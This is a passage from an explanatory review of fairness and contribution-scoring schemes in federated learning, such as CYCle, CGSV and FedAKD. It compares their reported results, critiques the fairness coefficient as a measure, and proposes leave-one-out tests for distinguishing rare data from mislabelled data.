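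The spread also measures evenness, not reward for contribution. Suppose two parties each reach 80% accuracy alone, and one supplies everything the joint model learns while the other sends zeros. If both end up with 85%, the spread is zero, which would count as success even though this is the free-riding that collaborative fairness should prevent. The spread is also zero if nobody collaborates, but the mean gain would show that.

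CYCle, the scheme that the paper proposes, has no central server that sees the updates. Parties learn from each other's predictions, which they exchange in encrypted form. Party $i$ computes two gradients on its own examples. One moves its model towards the true labels, and the other moves it towards party $j$'s predictions. If the cosine between the gradients is $c$, party $j$'s new reputation is

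$$\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;0.5+c)\bigr)$$

with the thresholds used in the experiments. Party $i$ averages this with the old reputation. It then shares its predictions with party $j$ with a probability equal to that reputation, apart from regular rounds in which everyone shares. Because party $i$ uses its own true labels, it needs neither a majority vote nor a common validation set. It still can't recognise the value of classes that its own data lack.

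In one experiment with small colour photographs, one party had 60% of the data and four others had 10% each. All four schemes used the same network:

| Scheme | Mean gain | Spread of gains |
|---|---|---|
| CFFL | 14.4 points | 9.8 |
| RFFL | 0.5 points | 6.7 |
| CGSV | 10.5 points | 11.2 |
| CYCle | 14.1 points | 6.2 |

CFFL had a slightly higher mean gain than CYCle. But Tastan and colleagues report that CYCle improved every party's model, while the other schemes made the largest contributor's model worse. This is a serious failure because these schemes are meant to keep strong parties in the group.

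CYCle's fairness can come with much lower accuracy. With a larger network and the same division of data, ordinary averaging reached a mean accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.7% for CYCle. The party with most of the data did not benefit from ordinary averaging, so the other four gained an average of at least 20 points. CYCle reduced the spread in gains from 9.1 to 1.4 points, mostly by shrinking those four parties' gains.

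### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers can check the scores without using standalone accuracy by deliberately damaging some parties' data and seeing whether those parties score lower. In CGSV's test, for example, parties with more wrong labels received lower scores.

Tastan and colleagues tested CYCle by giving five parties equal shares of data and changing 20%, 50% or 100% of the fifth party's labels. With no wrong labels, the first four parties had average reputations between 0.53 and 0.72. The fifth had 0.01 when 20% of its labels were wrong and 0 in the other two cases. CYCle therefore detected the wrong labels easily but did not measure how many there were. A party with 80% correct labels can still be useful, and in CGSV's test such a party kept more than half the score of a party with clean data. CYCle's reputation would be too harsh in this case if rewards were meant to be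 proportional to contribution.

Lin and colleagues ran a broader test on five datasets, covering digits, colour photographs, share prices, electricity use and tissue images. They added noise to the inputs or labels of some parties' data and compared the amount of noise with the average age of the model each party received. Since their scheme rewards good contributors with newer models, parties with noisier data should receive older ones.

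| Data | Correlation, noisy inputs | Correlation, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Colour photographs | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Share prices | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Electricity use | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Tissue images | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Ordinary averaging had correlations between −0.21 and 0.02, so Lin and colleagues' scheme does respond to data quality. Its correlations are far below the 0.95 or more that other schemes reach against standalone accuracy, but the comparison is rough. The scheme chooses at random who receives a new model, which weakens the link between score and reward. In one case, electricity use with noisy labels, q-FFL did better than the scheme, with a correlation of 0.60, even though q-FFL is designed to even out accuracy and not to reward contribution.

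Adding noise to some parties' data gives experimenters a known answer to check the scores against, which standalone accuracy does not. But noise usually lowers standalone accuracy too, so a scheme that merely favours parties with good standalone models would pass the test, even if it undervalued every specialist.

### Patient records from different states

Artificial divisions of image collections may be easier tests than real differences between organisations. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, presented in 2025, studies parties whose data differ in both amount and features. For instance, hospitals in one state may have older patients than those in another.

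The main experiment used 259,480 patient records from a commercial database to predict pancreatic cancer, with each US state as one party. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Method | Fairness coefficient | Average accuracy | Best party's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone models | 1, by definition | 70.4% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary averaging | −0.13 | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| CFFL | 0.53 | 69.6% | 73.3% |
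| CGSV | 0.46 | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| FedSAC | 0.71 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| FedAKD | 0.78 | 71.2% | 79.0% |

FedAKD, the paper's own method, was the only one of the ten joint methods tested whose average accuracy exceeded that of the standalone models, and only by 0.8 points. Under CFFL, CGSV and FedSAC, the average party would have had a more accurate model by training alone. Of these three, FedSAC had the highest coefficient but the lowest accuracy.

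The paper also found that, on these records, a simple count of each party's data followed standalone accuracy more closely than the contribution scores of CFFL or CGSV did. Such scores usually look much better in image experiments, which is a reason for caution about those experiments.

FedAKD has the best fairness coefficient in the table even though it does not score the parties, which is another reason to doubt the coefficient. Each party downloads the same joint model and trains a separate model of its own to fit its data and imitate the joint model's predictions. It then trains a copy of the joint model on only the examples that its own model classified correctly. The server averages these copies, weighted by the amount of data. A free-rider could therefore download the complete joint model in every round. Keeping separate models probably raises FedAKD's coefficient, because each party's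 final accuracy then stays closer to its standalone accuracy.

The paper may raise the coefficients further by testing each party's model on that party's own kind of data. Some parties have easier cases than others, which raises both their standalone and their final accuracy. On photographs of clothing, when parties differed in both features and amounts of data, ordinary averaging had coefficients between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on how much the features differed. At the middle setting, its 0.88 was higher than CFFL's 0.74 and CGSV's 0.57. Ordinary averaging shares equally, so it cannot have rewarded anyone for contributing more. The likely explanation is that some parties' cases were easier.

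Repeated runs also varied widely. When ten parties held different numbers of colour photographs, the average coefficient was 0.46 for CFFL (standard deviation 0.31) and 0.36 for CGSV (standard deviation 0.26). The CGSV paper reports 0.988 with ten parties and the same collection of photographs. The networks, divisions of data and tests differed, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat the coefficient as a general property of a scheme.

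### Telling rare data from wrong labels

A more demanding experiment would compare a party with rare, correctly labelled data to one with common, often mislabelled data and the same standalone accuracy. Suppose several ordinary parties have clean images of the digits 0 to 7, party R has clean images of 6 to 9, and party M has images of 0 to 7 with many wrong labels. On a balanced test, R can get at most 40% alone, so the researcher changes M's labels until its standalone model also gets 40%.

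The next step is to retrain the joint model without each party in turn. Without R, no remaining party has any 8s or 9s, so the joint model can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Without M, it loses little accuracy and may improve. A useful score should therefore rank R well above M across runs with different random seeds.

The fairness coefficient can't show whether a scheme passes. Take two ordinary parties with standalone accuracies of 75%, along with R and M at 40%:

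| Models received by R and M | Fairness coefficient |
|---|---|
| R gets 90%, M gets 50% | 0.66 |
| R gets 50%, M gets 90% | 0.66 |
| Both get 70% | 1 |

The ordinary parties get 95% in all three cases. The coefficient is the same whether the system rewards the right party or the wrong one, and it is perfect if the system treats them alike. Researchers would have to compare the scores with the results of retraining rather than rely on the coefficient.

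The experiments reported for FPPDL, FDPDDL, CFFL, RFFL, CGSV, CYCle and FedAKD do not include this comparison. Xu and Lyu leave to future work the closely related problem of how a server can reliably distinguish parties that deliberately mislabel one class from honest parties with smaller or poorer datasets.

### From simulation to a live group

In all of these experiments, the researchers had all the data and divided them among simulated parties. None took place in a live federation, where separate organisations train on data that only they hold. Xu and Lyu ran all of RFFL's parties on one machine with four graphics processors. The patient records came from real care, but one research team had access to all of them. In the FPPDL paper, Lyu and colleagues list real deployment as future work.

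Simulated parties also can't refuse to join, hold back their best records or leave, so the experiments can't show whether unequal rewards would persuade a large bank or hospital to take part.

A live group could test the scores before using them by giving everyone the same model for a trial period, recording what each party would have received under the scores, and then retraining with one party left out at a time. For 13 institutions, the number in Swift's trial, this would take 14 training runs, including one with everybody. Leaving out one party at a time would miss the value of data that two parties both hold, so the group should also leave out pairs with similar data. If the scores clearly disagreed with how much worse the model became in these runs, the group would find out before anyone had received a worse model because of them.
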